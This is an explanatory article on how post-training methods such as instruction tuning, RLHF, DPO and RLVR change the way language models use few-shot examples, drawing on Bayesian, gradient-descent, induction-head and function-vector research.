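# How instruction tuning and RLHF change the way language models use in-context examples

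## Few-shot examples and the training that turns a base model into an assistant

A large language model takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a continuation. A user can get the model to do a particular task by giving it a few finished instances of the task followed by an unfinished one. Each finished instance, an input together with its output, is called an in-context example, or demonstration. A few-shot prompt contains a few of these examples, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. Researchers use the term in-context learning when the content of a prompt changes what the model does while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. Nearly all the models that the public uses have been trained further since they learned to predict text, and this changes what they do with examples.

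Take this prompt:

```
Review: I laughed from the first scene to the last.
Label: positive

Review: A waste of two good actors.
Label: negative

Review: The best thing I have seen all year.
Label: positive

Review: The ending nearly makes up for a slow first hour.
Label:
```

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, will very probably put "positive" or "negative" after the last colon. It will then invent a fifth review, label it, and continue this way until something cuts it off. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a real example. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and ran on through the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. Post-training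 is everything developers do to a model after pretraining to get from the first kind of behavior to the second.

On the review prompt, an assistant will usually give one label and stop, though it may write a full sentence or say that the review is mixed. People decided that it should treat the text as a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The instructions for the people who rated InstructGPT's outputs cover almost exactly this prompt. When a prompt gave several movie reviews with their sentiments and then one review without, the raters could assume that the task was to predict the missing sentiment.

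### Three ways to read the same examples

If the model answers "positive", we can tell little from that answer alone about how it used the three examples, because at least three readings lead to the same word.

If the model treats the examples as a command, it should label the fourth review the way the others are labeled, even when other text in the prompt conflicts with this. One test is to put "Name the thing the last reviewer complains about" at the top of the prompt. A model that still answers "positive" is following the examples over the instruction. On the other two readings, it should answer something like "pacing", because the instruction explicitly changes the question.

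If the examples act as a format cue, they show only what an answer looks like: one lowercase word with no explanation. Varying form and content separately tests for this. If the labels are in capitals, the answer should be in capitals too. If the labels are swapped, so that praise is labeled "negative" and complaints "positive", the answer should not change, because the model still classifies sentiment by its prior, meaning the judgment it would make without the examples. A model that treats the examples as a command would follow the swap. A format cue also doesn't limit the answer to the labels shown, so the model could answer "mixed", which is also one lowercase word.

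The fourth review is deliberately lukewarm to illustrate the remaining reading, in which the examples act as a limit. Suppose that a model, asked for the sentiment in a word and sampled a hundred times without examples, answers "mixed" thirty times. If adding the three examples brings that down to zero, although nothing in the prompt rules "mixed" out, they have narrowed the set of answers the model tries. Examples can also limit methods. If each one included reasoning that counted angry words, a limited model would count angry words in the fourth review too, and miss that the sentence's meaning depends on "nearly". A limit gives way more easily than a command, so one added line saying that "mixed" is allowed should bring the word back. Unlike a format cue, a limit removes answers that already had the right form.

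Nothing stops a model from combining these, for instance by copying the form rigidly while treating the labels as a hint.

### What each kind of training does

Pretraining uses large amounts of text, which software splits into tokens. These are words or pieces of words, drawn from a vocabulary that *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts at 50,000 to 200,000 entries. One open collection, Dolma, holds three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from a public web archive. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually did. No one labels the text as good or bad. But web text contains many lists that repeat the same operation, such as pages of trivia questions with their answers, and a model that predicts these pages well has to pick up the pattern partway through. The next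 section covers how the model infers the task.

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, keeps the same objective and changes the data. The model now sees prompts paired with chosen responses, and training raises the probability of those responses token by token. Developers usually exclude the prompt from the loss, as Lambert explains, so the model learns to produce answers and not to predict users' questions. When the prompts are instructions, the practice is called instruction tuning. The chosen response is the target, and training doesn't compare it with a worse one. InstructGPT's SFT training set had about 13,000 prompts, most written by hired labelers. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers write an instruction with several query-and-response pairs, then built multiple training items from each instruction by drawing different sets of those pairs. Labeler-written prompts had a median length of 324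 tokens and their responses a median of 18, which is consistent with prompts that contained several examples. InstructGPT's fine-tuning therefore included few-shot prompts, with a response that continued the pattern as the target.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with human judgments, which for InstructGPT were labelers' rankings of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, was trained on these rankings to give each response a single score, with the gap between two scores reflecting the odds that a labeler would prefer one response to the other. The language model then wrote responses to some 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored each response as a whole, and the reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty kept the model close to its SFT version. The optimum of this trade-off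 has an exact formula, which matters later for output diversity. This training rewards whatever raters tend to like. If they tend to prefer a bare "positive" to a paragraph of film criticism, or the reverse, the model will shift that way even on prompts no rater saw. The rankings are also noisy, as InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

DPO, like RLHF, is a form of preference training, and it uses the same sort of data without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with a simple classification-style loss, can match or beat existing RLHF methods. Training widens the gap between the two responses' probabilities, each measured relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. In the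 standard version, the model learns from a fixed set of responses, whereas in RLHF it learns from responses it generates during training.

The newest of these methods, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the judge with a program. It uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers may train on the same problems hundreds of times. RLVR is the main method behind reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. It depends heavily on what the model could already do. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one exact movie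 quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time stayed near that rate for 40 training steps before learning it, and a smaller one that began near 0.5% never learned it. They found that with partial credit for near misses, training can also teach behavior that was almost absent at the start.

Current assistants have been through several of these stages in sequence. Tülu 3, whose full recipe is public, was trained on about a million SFT examples, then on about a million preference pairs, then with RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts. Several 2026 recipes that Lambert describes also train separate specialist models, more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then merge their skills into one final model. So if a released assistant handles the review prompt differently from its base model, any stage could be responsible, and finding out which requires comparing checkpoints saved between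 stages.

### Where the examples sit in a chat

Post-training also gives the model a fixed layout for conversations. A chat template is code that turns a list of messages, each with a role, into one string of tokens. The usual roles are system (standing instructions from the developer), user and assistant. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. The string ends with the marker that starts an assistant message, which cues the model to write one. The model finishes its message by producing the end marker. A base model has no such layout, which is partly why it goes on to write a fifth review.

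The template creates a choice that did not exist for GPT-3. All four reviews can go into a single user message, with the three labels as part of the user's text. Alternatively, each of the first three reviews can be a user message and its label an assistant message, so that the prompt shows the assistant having already answered three times. Only the tokens around the reviews and labels differ, but there is some reason to expect the model to follow the examples more closely in the second arrangement. In multi-turn SFT data, earlier assistant messages are normally ones that the trainers were content with, and in some recipes they are themselves training targets, so a model has seen many conversations in which the next reply resembles the previous ones. This argument is based on how the data look and needs testing for each model. Because the arrangement may affect the results, a description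 of a "few-shot prompting" experiment with an assistant is incomplete without it.

### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

Few-shot prompting became a standard technique with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained this 175-billion-parameter base model and tested it with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in its context window, typically 10 to 100, without updating the weights. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On most tasks, the gain from examples grew with model size. They left open whether the model was learning a task from the examples or recognizing one it had met in pretraining. They also thought zero-shot prompts were sometimes unfairly hard. For instance, an instruction to make a table of 200-meter world records leaves the table's contents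 and format unclear, whereas an example would show both.

The following year two groups trained models to perform tasks without examples. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on 62 existing datasets rewritten as instructions, with ten wordings for each dataset. One of their illustrations is the review task: "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" For classification tasks they also appended a list of the permitted answers under the heading OPTIONS. The question and the list make explicit what the three labeled reviews only imply. The team tested the resulting model, FLAN, on kinds of task excluded from its training. Without examples, it beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. When the team fine-tuned on the same data without the instructions, results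 on new tasks were much worse, so practice on many tasks does not explain the whole gain. Adding examples still improved FLAN in every group of tasks, most of all where the output is long or complex, as in translation. Wei and colleagues suggest that examples help by making the output format clearer.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, did much the same with a far smaller model. Thirty-six contributors wrote varied prompts for existing datasets, and none of the prompts required worked examples. The 11-billion-parameter model trained on them, T0, matched or exceeded zero-shot GPT-3, a model about 16 times its size, on 9 of 11 datasets from held-out tasks.

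InstructGPT moved from academic datasets to prompts that customers had typed, and added RLHF. Raters preferred its outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time. That few-shot prompt was a single general-purpose prefix, placed before every instruction to put GPT-3 into an instruction-following mode. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour searching for the best prefix. It did not contain examples of the user's own task. The comparison therefore shows that training a model to follow instructions works better than prompting it to, but not how an instruction compares with a few well-chosen examples of the task. The result on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 is somewhat closer to that question, because those prompts relied more on patterns, such as a run of labeled tweets with the last label missing. Raters preferred InstructGPT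 there too, by similar margins.

After this, zero-shot instructions replaced few-shot prompts for many tasks. Lambert writes that early evaluations put three to eight or more examples before each question, and that from 2022 developers increasingly tested assistants with the question alone. Developers still more often score base models, which do not reliably respond to a question with an answer, by the probabilities they assign to the possible answers. Published scores for a base model and the assistant built on it can therefore come from different prompts and scoring rules. When they do, the difference between the scores is weak evidence of whether post-training changed how the model uses examples.

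## How a pretrained model infers a task from examples

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a task from the examples in its prompt or recognized one from its training data. Researchers have since proposed several accounts of how a model gets from the examples to an answer. The Bayesian account can be compatible with the others, because it describes what an ideal predictor would compute, while they describe mechanisms that might compute something like it. The accounts do differ in what post-training could change.

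### Examples as evidence about the task

Most documents follow a consistent pattern. A short biography, for example, gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model predicts the next word better if it infers that the text is a biography. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that few-shot prompts make use of this ability to infer the pattern. No ordinary document strings together "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", but the lines share a hidden pattern of name followed by nationality, and GPT-3 assigns its highest probability to "Polish".

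Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits its pretraining data exactly. Its prediction is then an average over every task that could have produced the prompt, weighted by how probable each task is:

```
p(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of  p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

p(task | prompt)  is proportional to  p(prompt | task) × p(task)
```

The second line is Bayes' rule. Its last factor, p(task), is the prior over tasks. The examples enter through p(prompt | task), and they only shift probability among tasks that the model already represents.

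Suppose the labels in the movie review example are swapped, and there are only two candidate tasks. In the normal task, the label matches the review's sentiment 90% of the time, and in the flipped task it is the opposite 90% of the time. After pretraining, the model's prior odds are 99 to 1 in favor of the normal task. The label "negative" on a rave review has probability 0.1 under the normal task and 0.9 under the flipped one, so each such example divides those odds by nine.

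| Flipped examples in the prompt | Odds, normal to flipped | Probability of a flipped answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 11% |
| 1 | 11 to 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 46% |
| 3 | 1 to 7.4 | 80% |
| 4 | 1 to 66 | 89% |

The last column comes from the averaging formula. After two examples, the normal task has probability 0.55 and the flipped task 0.45, which gives 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.46. Most of the change happens between the first and third examples, so a model that keeps giving the same answers after one contrary example may still be updating correctly from a strong prior.

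In general, the weight of a wrong task shrinks in proportion to exp(n × r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example between the wrong task and the right one. Here r is minus the logarithm of 9, or about −2.2. Real prompts are more complicated because the jump from one unrelated example to the next is improbable under any task. Xie and colleagues proved that the right task still ends up with the most weight as the number of examples grows, provided each example carries more signal than these jumps add in error. Longer examples carry more signal, and some of it comes from the inputs alone.

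A test of this idea used a small artificial language, with about 10 million tokens of text generated from five hidden concepts. Small transformers (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) trained on this text got better as prompts gained more and longer examples. Extra examples did not help when the training text had only one concept or random transitions between tokens. The improvement therefore depended on having to infer a hidden concept during training. The small models also reproduced two oddities of GPT-3: reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, and in some settings a few examples gave worse results than none.

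The same experiments show the account's limits. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training text. Larger models also made better use of examples even when their pretraining loss was the same. Accuracy rose from 81% to 85% between 12 and 16 layers, which a theory about the training distribution alone cannot explain.

### Recognizing a known task and learning a new mapping

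*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a real language model can do more than select a task it already knows. It distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the kinds of inputs and labels in the prompt and then answers from its prior, ignoring which label goes with which input. In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from the input-label pairs.

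The study tested only base models, from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. It used 16 classification datasets and three versions of the prompt. The first version had the correct labels. The second had random labels, so the examples could only help the model recognize the task. The third replaced the label words with arbitrary symbols such as numbers, assigned to classes at random for each prompt, and included no instruction naming the task, so the model had to learn from the pairs of inputs and labels.

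With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about ten points, and larger models or more examples helped little. With arbitrary symbols, small models improved little as they got more examples, while large ones improved steeply. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with the symbols as with the real labels. Models improved less steeply on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

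This does not refute the Bayesian account. A model that already represents sentiment only has to infer whether 0 or 1 stands for "positive", which is one bit of information. Mapping numbers to sentiments could itself be a task that the model represents. Pan and colleagues concede that some of what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition.

### Examples as steps of gradient descent

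If a mapping is new, the model needs some way to fit it to the examples. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer can use attention to get the effect of such a step without changing its own weights. In attention, each position in the text collects information from other positions in proportion to how well they match.

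A small case shows how. The prompt contains two examples, input 1 with output 2 and input 3 with output 6, and then asks about input 2. Fit the line y = wx, starting from w = 0, by one step of gradient descent on half the mean squared error with a learning rate of 0.2:

```
w = (0.2 / 2) × (1 × 2 + 3 × 6) = 2        prediction: 2 × 2 = 4
```

The same sum can be done in another order, without ever computing w:

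```
prediction = 0.1 × [ (1 × 2) × 2  +  (3 × 2) × 6 ] = 4
```

Each example now contributes its output, 2 or 6, multiplied by the product of its input with the new input. An attention layer without softmax, the usual normalizing step, does exactly this. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers on a stream of regression problems. A single trained layer behaved almost identically to one step of gradient descent, and deeper stacks of layers did better than plain gradient descent. The researchers expected this to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

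In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with the normal softmax on similar problems and compared them with textbook methods. On data without noise, their main model agreed closely with least squares, the exact best fit, and much less with a single gradient step. The method that best matched the model changed with the model's depth and the noise in the data, and large models resembled Bayesian estimators. One of these methods, ridge regression, pulls the fitted weights toward zero, as does Bayesian inference with a prior that favors small weights, so the learning account and the Bayesian account can describe the same computation.

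It is doubtful that any of this carries over to language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that these transformers were trained only on sequences of regression examples. The results show that the architecture can do this, but not that a model trained on web text does. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues also requires some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and those in Meta's LLaMA have far fewer.

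Shen and colleagues used the order of examples to test whether in-context learning works by gradient descent. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference, but order matters a good deal in a prompt. Variants that take examples one at a time do depend on order, but much less than the base model LLaMA-7B did when prompted. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples from its prompt and compared the ten most likely next tokens. The fine-tuned and prompted models agreed less than two prompts with the same examples in different orders did. The researchers could not check every part of the network that might contain a small internal learner, so a restricted version of the gradient descent hypothesis remains possible.

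*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on Llama3-8B, using pairs of whole numbers below 100 labeled "Baz" or "Rud" according to which side of a straight line they fell on. Prompting and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy from the same examples but generalized differently. The prompted model tended more than the fine-tuned one to label pairs by which number was larger, a bias presumably left over from pretraining. Fine-tuning also grouped the model's internal representations into two clusters, one per label, while prompting kept the representations of different inputs distinct.

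In that study, when the examples strictly alternated between the two classes, the model gave every query the label due next, even for number pairs that had already appeared in the prompt with the other label. This result fits neither Bayesian updating on the numbers nor gradient descent.

### Copying what came before

The best-understood copying mechanism in transformers is the induction head. An attention head is one of several attention units that work in parallel within a layer, and an induction head makes repeated sequences repeat again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used the opening of *Harry Potter* as an illustration, where "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley". The mechanism takes two heads in different layers:

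1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's representation a record of the token just before it. "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" preceded it.
2. When "Mrs" comes up again, the induction head looks for earlier positions whose record matches "Mrs", and finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

This gives the wrong answer at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", and models got worse at predicting that name after they formed induction heads.

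On the original review prompt, a head that copies literally would look up what followed each earlier "Label:" and promote "positive" twice and "negative" once. This would steer the model toward the right set of labels, but it would also favor "positive" just because that label appears more often. To choose well, a head would have to find earlier reviews with a similar meaning and copy their labels. Olsson and colleagues found that some induction heads do make loose matches like this, and proposed that such heads carry out most in-context learning.

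"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives strong evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models. The heads appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the benefit models got from a longer context more than doubled over the same period. One-layer models, which can't chain two heads together, showed neither change, but they gained the benefit too when they were modified so that a single layer could match on the preceding token. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed nearly all of the benefit. The evidence for large models was correlational.

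Earlier work on induction heads measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is not the same as solving a task from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) instead measured accuracy on prompts with ten examples, using 12 base models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors, which are compact internal codes for a task. Some heads score high as both types, which had made earlier experiments hard to interpret. In models above a billion parameters, disabling only the induction heads that were not also strong function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads lowered it much more. On the 500th-token measure, induction heads mattered more in most models, so much of the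 disagreement about which heads matter comes from using different measures. Many function-vector heads also started as induction heads earlier in training, but no induction heads started as function-vector heads.

Models still rely heavily on copying when they have little other information to use. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers tested models on synthetic token sequences after silencing every induction head. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion lost most of its accuracy. Silencing random heads had little effect. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) links induction heads to task recognition, which Pan and colleagues distinguished from task learning. Removing recognition heads stopped models from identifying the set of labels, while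 removing a separate group of learning heads mainly made them choose the wrong label.

Copying is also visible in a model's outputs. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating strings of random words also produced the effect. When only two tokens stayed the same across otherwise random sentences, the earlier one raised the probability of the later one to about 0.4 if they were adjacent and 0.2 at any greater distance. The effect grew with model size. Yan and colleagues trace this copying to ordinary text, since the more often a word has appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia, the more likely it is to appear again.

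This kind of repetition can help a model keep to the answer format. In multiple-choice prompts, Yan and colleagues blanked out the questions and option texts in the examples, and LLaMA-65B still kept to A, B, C and D. When they replaced the option letters and the word "Answer:" with equivalents, it kept to those letters much less. But repetition can also lead to wrong answers. After a series of examples answered "True", the same model also answered "True" when asked whether a report of falling revenue was positive.

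### Do models update as Bayes' rule says?

Nobody knows the ideal posterior for movie reviews, so a test needs a simpler case. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is initially equally probable. After t flips with h heads, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1) / (t + 2). Eight heads in ten flips give 9/12, or 0.75.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested base models and their instruction-tuned versions, most of them with 2 to 8 billion parameters. With no flips in the prompt, all of them favored heads. Describing the coin's bias in words barely helped the base models, which still gave heads a probability of 60 to 80% whatever the description. Tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the coin always landed the same way. Including example flips in the prompt worked better than describing the bias.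 In both the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, as few as three flips brought a large improvement, although even a hundred did not make the models' probabilities fully match the coin's bias.

They then switched the coin halfway, from 75% heads for 50 flips to 25% for the next 50, and fitted a version of Bayes' rule that forgets. At each flip, the running counts of heads and tails are both multiplied by a number γ before the new result is added. A γ of 1 is the ordinary rule for a fixed coin, and lower values favor recent flips. Every model's best fit was below 1. For the three families with both versions in the results, it came out as follows:

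| Model | γ, base | γ, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

In a long sequence, the latest flip gets a share of 1 − γ of the total weight. For Llama, that share rises from 12% in the base model to 53% in the tuned one, while for Mistral it falls from 31% to 9%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models are generally quicker to switch, but only two of the three model pairs support this. Calling the behavior Bayesian is also less justified when γ is low, because a model that puts half its weight on the last flip is close to repeating it, and copying would produce much the same curve.

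Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *BayesBench* on seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, presenting one coin flip per conversation turn. The predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models' predictions stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' predictions often moved too far toward 0 or 100% for moderately biased coins. Repeated tokens reinforcing themselves could explain the overshooting, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Small models also gave noticeably different forecasts when all the flips came in a single prompt, which should make no difference to a Bayesian. Because the test included no base models, the results can't show whether post-training caused any of the errors.

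A more abstract test doesn't require knowing the model's prior. If the order of the evidence doesn't matter, a Bayesian's forecast must equal the average of what the forecast will be after one more observation, which statisticians call the martingale property. After a single head, the formula above gives a 2/3 probability of heads. Another head, with probability 2/3, would raise this to 3/4, and a tail, with probability 1/3, would lower it to 1/2, so the average is still 2/3. Falck, Wang and Holmes published evidence in 2024 that language models violate this property and, as *AutoElicit* (2024) recounts, argued that the models' in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian. Together with the coin results, this suggests using Bayes' rule to measure how far a model's updates are off, rather than as a literal description of what it computes.

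### What post-training could change

On the Bayesian account, post-training could change the prior over tasks or the weight each example carries, and the two are easy to confuse. In the earlier example with swapped labels, the flipped task becomes more likely than the normal one at the third example. Raising the prior odds for the normal task from 99:1 to 9,999:1 would delay that switch to the fifth example. So would keeping the prior and reducing the factor by which each example shifts the odds from nine to three. Counting the examples needed for the switch therefore can't distinguish the two changes, but measuring its steepness can, because the fifth example brings the odds for the flipped task to 5.9:1 with the stronger prior and only 2.5:1 with the weaker examples.

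In the gradient-descent account, post-training could change where the implicit fitting starts, which acts like a prior, or the size of each step, which acts like the weight given to each example.

Copying strength is separate from the prior and need not change with it. Copying responds to repetition whether or not the repetition is informative, so if post-training strengthened it, a run of identical answers would make the same answer more likely next, even when the new input required a different one. A model with both a stiffer prior and stronger copying after post-training would be slow to adopt an unfamiliar mapping from a few varied examples, yet would readily repeat an answer given five times in a row.

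## How fine-tuning adds instruction following alongside learning from examples

To get the capital of Egypt from a model, a user can write "Japan: Tokyo" and "Chile: Santiago" before "Egypt:", or replace those examples with the instruction "Map a country to its capital city". Either prompt should produce "Cairo". Instruction tuning makes the second kind of prompt more reliable, but it is not obvious whether tuning connects instructions to the mechanism that already handles examples or creates a separate one.

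### One hidden task, two kinds of evidence

The Bayesian account from the previous section has no place for instructions, but adding one is easy. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, treat an instruction as one more piece of evidence about the hidden task:

```
p(prompt | task) = p(instruction | task) × p(example 1 | task) × p(example 2 | task) × ... × p(new input | task)
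```

In the earlier case of swapped review labels, the prior odds were 99 to 1 for the normal task, and each flipped example divided them by nine. Suppose the prompt opens with "Label praise negative and complaints positive", and the model assigns that sentence 729 times as much probability if the task is flipped. Since 729 is 9 × 9 × 9, the instruction has the same effect as three flipped examples, and the odds are 7.4 to 1 for the flipped task before any example appears. In these terms, instruction tuning raises the factor. A model that had learned only a loose connection between such sentences and the text that follows them might use a factor of 9, which makes the instruction equivalent to one example.

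Each new example gives the model independent evidence about the task, but repeating the instruction should add none. Tong and colleagues use this to show that examples can make up for a badly worded instruction, because the harm from the wording is fixed while the evidence from examples keeps growing. They illustrate this with "revert", which means "reply" in Indian English but mostly "undo" in the coding data that models train on. Their proof depends on an assumption about how the model treats wording it never saw paired with the task, and that assumption can't be verified from the pretraining data alone.

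A network could weigh these two kinds of evidence by one internal route or by two, and finding out which means looking inside it.

### Extracting a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first ran a crude test on GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it many prompts containing examples of antonyms and averaged its internal state at the last token, partway through the network. They then added that average to the model's state while it read a single new word with no examples. GPT-J produced the antonym 24.3% of the time, so something in the average evidently represented the task of giving the opposite.

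To isolate it, they worked head by head:

1. Collect few-shot prompts for one task that the model answers correctly. Record what each attention head outputs at the last token, and average this over the prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that Japan goes with Santiago and Chile with Paris. The prompt has the same words as before but no longer demonstrates a rule. Note the probability of the right answer, "Cairo".
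3. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1. The rise in the probability of "Cairo" is that head's score. If the probability goes from 0.05 to 0.12, the head scores 0.07 on this prompt.
4. Do this for every head, average the scores over many prompts and tasks, and keep the best heads. Todd and colleagues kept 10 in GPT-J, 20 in Llama 2 7B and 100 in Llama 2 70B.
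5. For any one task, add up the averages that those heads had in step 1. The sum is the function vector for that task.

The same heads therefore serve every task, and only their outputs differ. They mostly attend to the answers in the examples.

Adding the vector about a third of the way through the layers restored much of the examples' effect. Across six simple tasks with no examples in the prompt, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages count only inputs that the model gets right with ten examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector recovers. The vector also worked in running text unlike a few-shot prompt. Given "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, which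 suggests that it starts a computation that later layers finish, rather than holding the answer itself.

Todd and colleagues used only base models. So a compact code for "the task these examples show" exists before any post-training.

### Instructions recruit mostly different heads

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, ran the same procedure on instructions. They had a large Llama model write instructions for each task after seeing examples of it, and used the five that worked best with the model under study. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so for step 2 they substituted text unrelated to the task: strings of tokens about as probable under the model as the instruction, short passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for another task.

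The study used 50 datasets of short tasks, such as translating a word or forming a plural. It had to leave out sentiment classification and a few similar tasks because the generated instructions often failed to specify the form of the answer, which a few labeled examples would show.

The procedure worked, and in the best models an instruction vector raised accuracy on bare inputs from under 20% to over 50%. But most of the attention heads behind it were different from those used for examples. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had 4 in common in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. This overlap is larger than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share less than one on average.

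Adding both kinds of vector usually raised accuracy more than adding either one, which suggests that they carry somewhat different information. This evidence is limited because adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention. The advantage of combining the two kinds was clearer when the researchers chose the best layer for each model.

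In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues built vectors from the heads they had found with instructions, but used those heads' outputs on few-shot prompts. They also tried the reverse, taking the heads they had found with examples and using their outputs on instruction prompts. The first combination usually lost less accuracy than the second. They interpret this to mean that instruction following draws on heads that already play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are of little use for instructions.

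The small overlap may be misleading because Step 3 scores heads one at a time, and instructions may act through several components that matter only together. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, found this in the OLMo-2 models, whose developers released the checkpoint from each training stage. They gave the model an animal's name without an instruction, preceded by a filler token, and replaced the filler's internal state with the state from the end of an instruction such as "state whether or not it can fly". Copying the state at two layers at once helped more than the sum of the effects of copying it at each layer alone. A method that tests single heads would underestimate such components. In the four models that Davidson and colleagues studied most closely, the top heads for examples scored on average two to five times higher than those for instructions,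 and some of that gap could come from the method.

### What post-training changes inside the model

In both Llama models, the number of heads shared by examples and instructions was the same before and after post-training, and the patterns that examples and instructions produced in those heads became no more alike. Post-training did shift the heads specific to instructions, which were several layers deeper than those specific to examples in the base models but at almost the same depth in the post-trained models.

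Davidson and colleagues then took instruction vectors from post-trained models and added them to the corresponding base models. In three of the five base models, this brought accuracy close to what the same vectors achieved in the post-trained versions. In the two Llama-3.2 models, it had almost no effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Where it worked, the base model could already translate the word or name the capital, and the vector could trigger that ability even though it came from a model the base model had never been trained to match.

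In the OLMo-2 checkpoints, vectors from instructions were weak in the 7-billion-parameter base model, better after SFT and better again after DPO. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference. Vectors from examples worked at every stage.

Davidson and colleagues' accuracy figures complicate the view they lean toward, that models can learn from examples without post-training but need it to follow instructions. The table gives average accuracy with ordinary prompts and no added vectors.

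| Model | Ten examples, base | Ten examples, post-trained | Instruction only, base | Instruction only, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 74% | 80% | 58% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 79% | 71% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 85% | 77% | 85% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73% | 77% | 82% | 84% |

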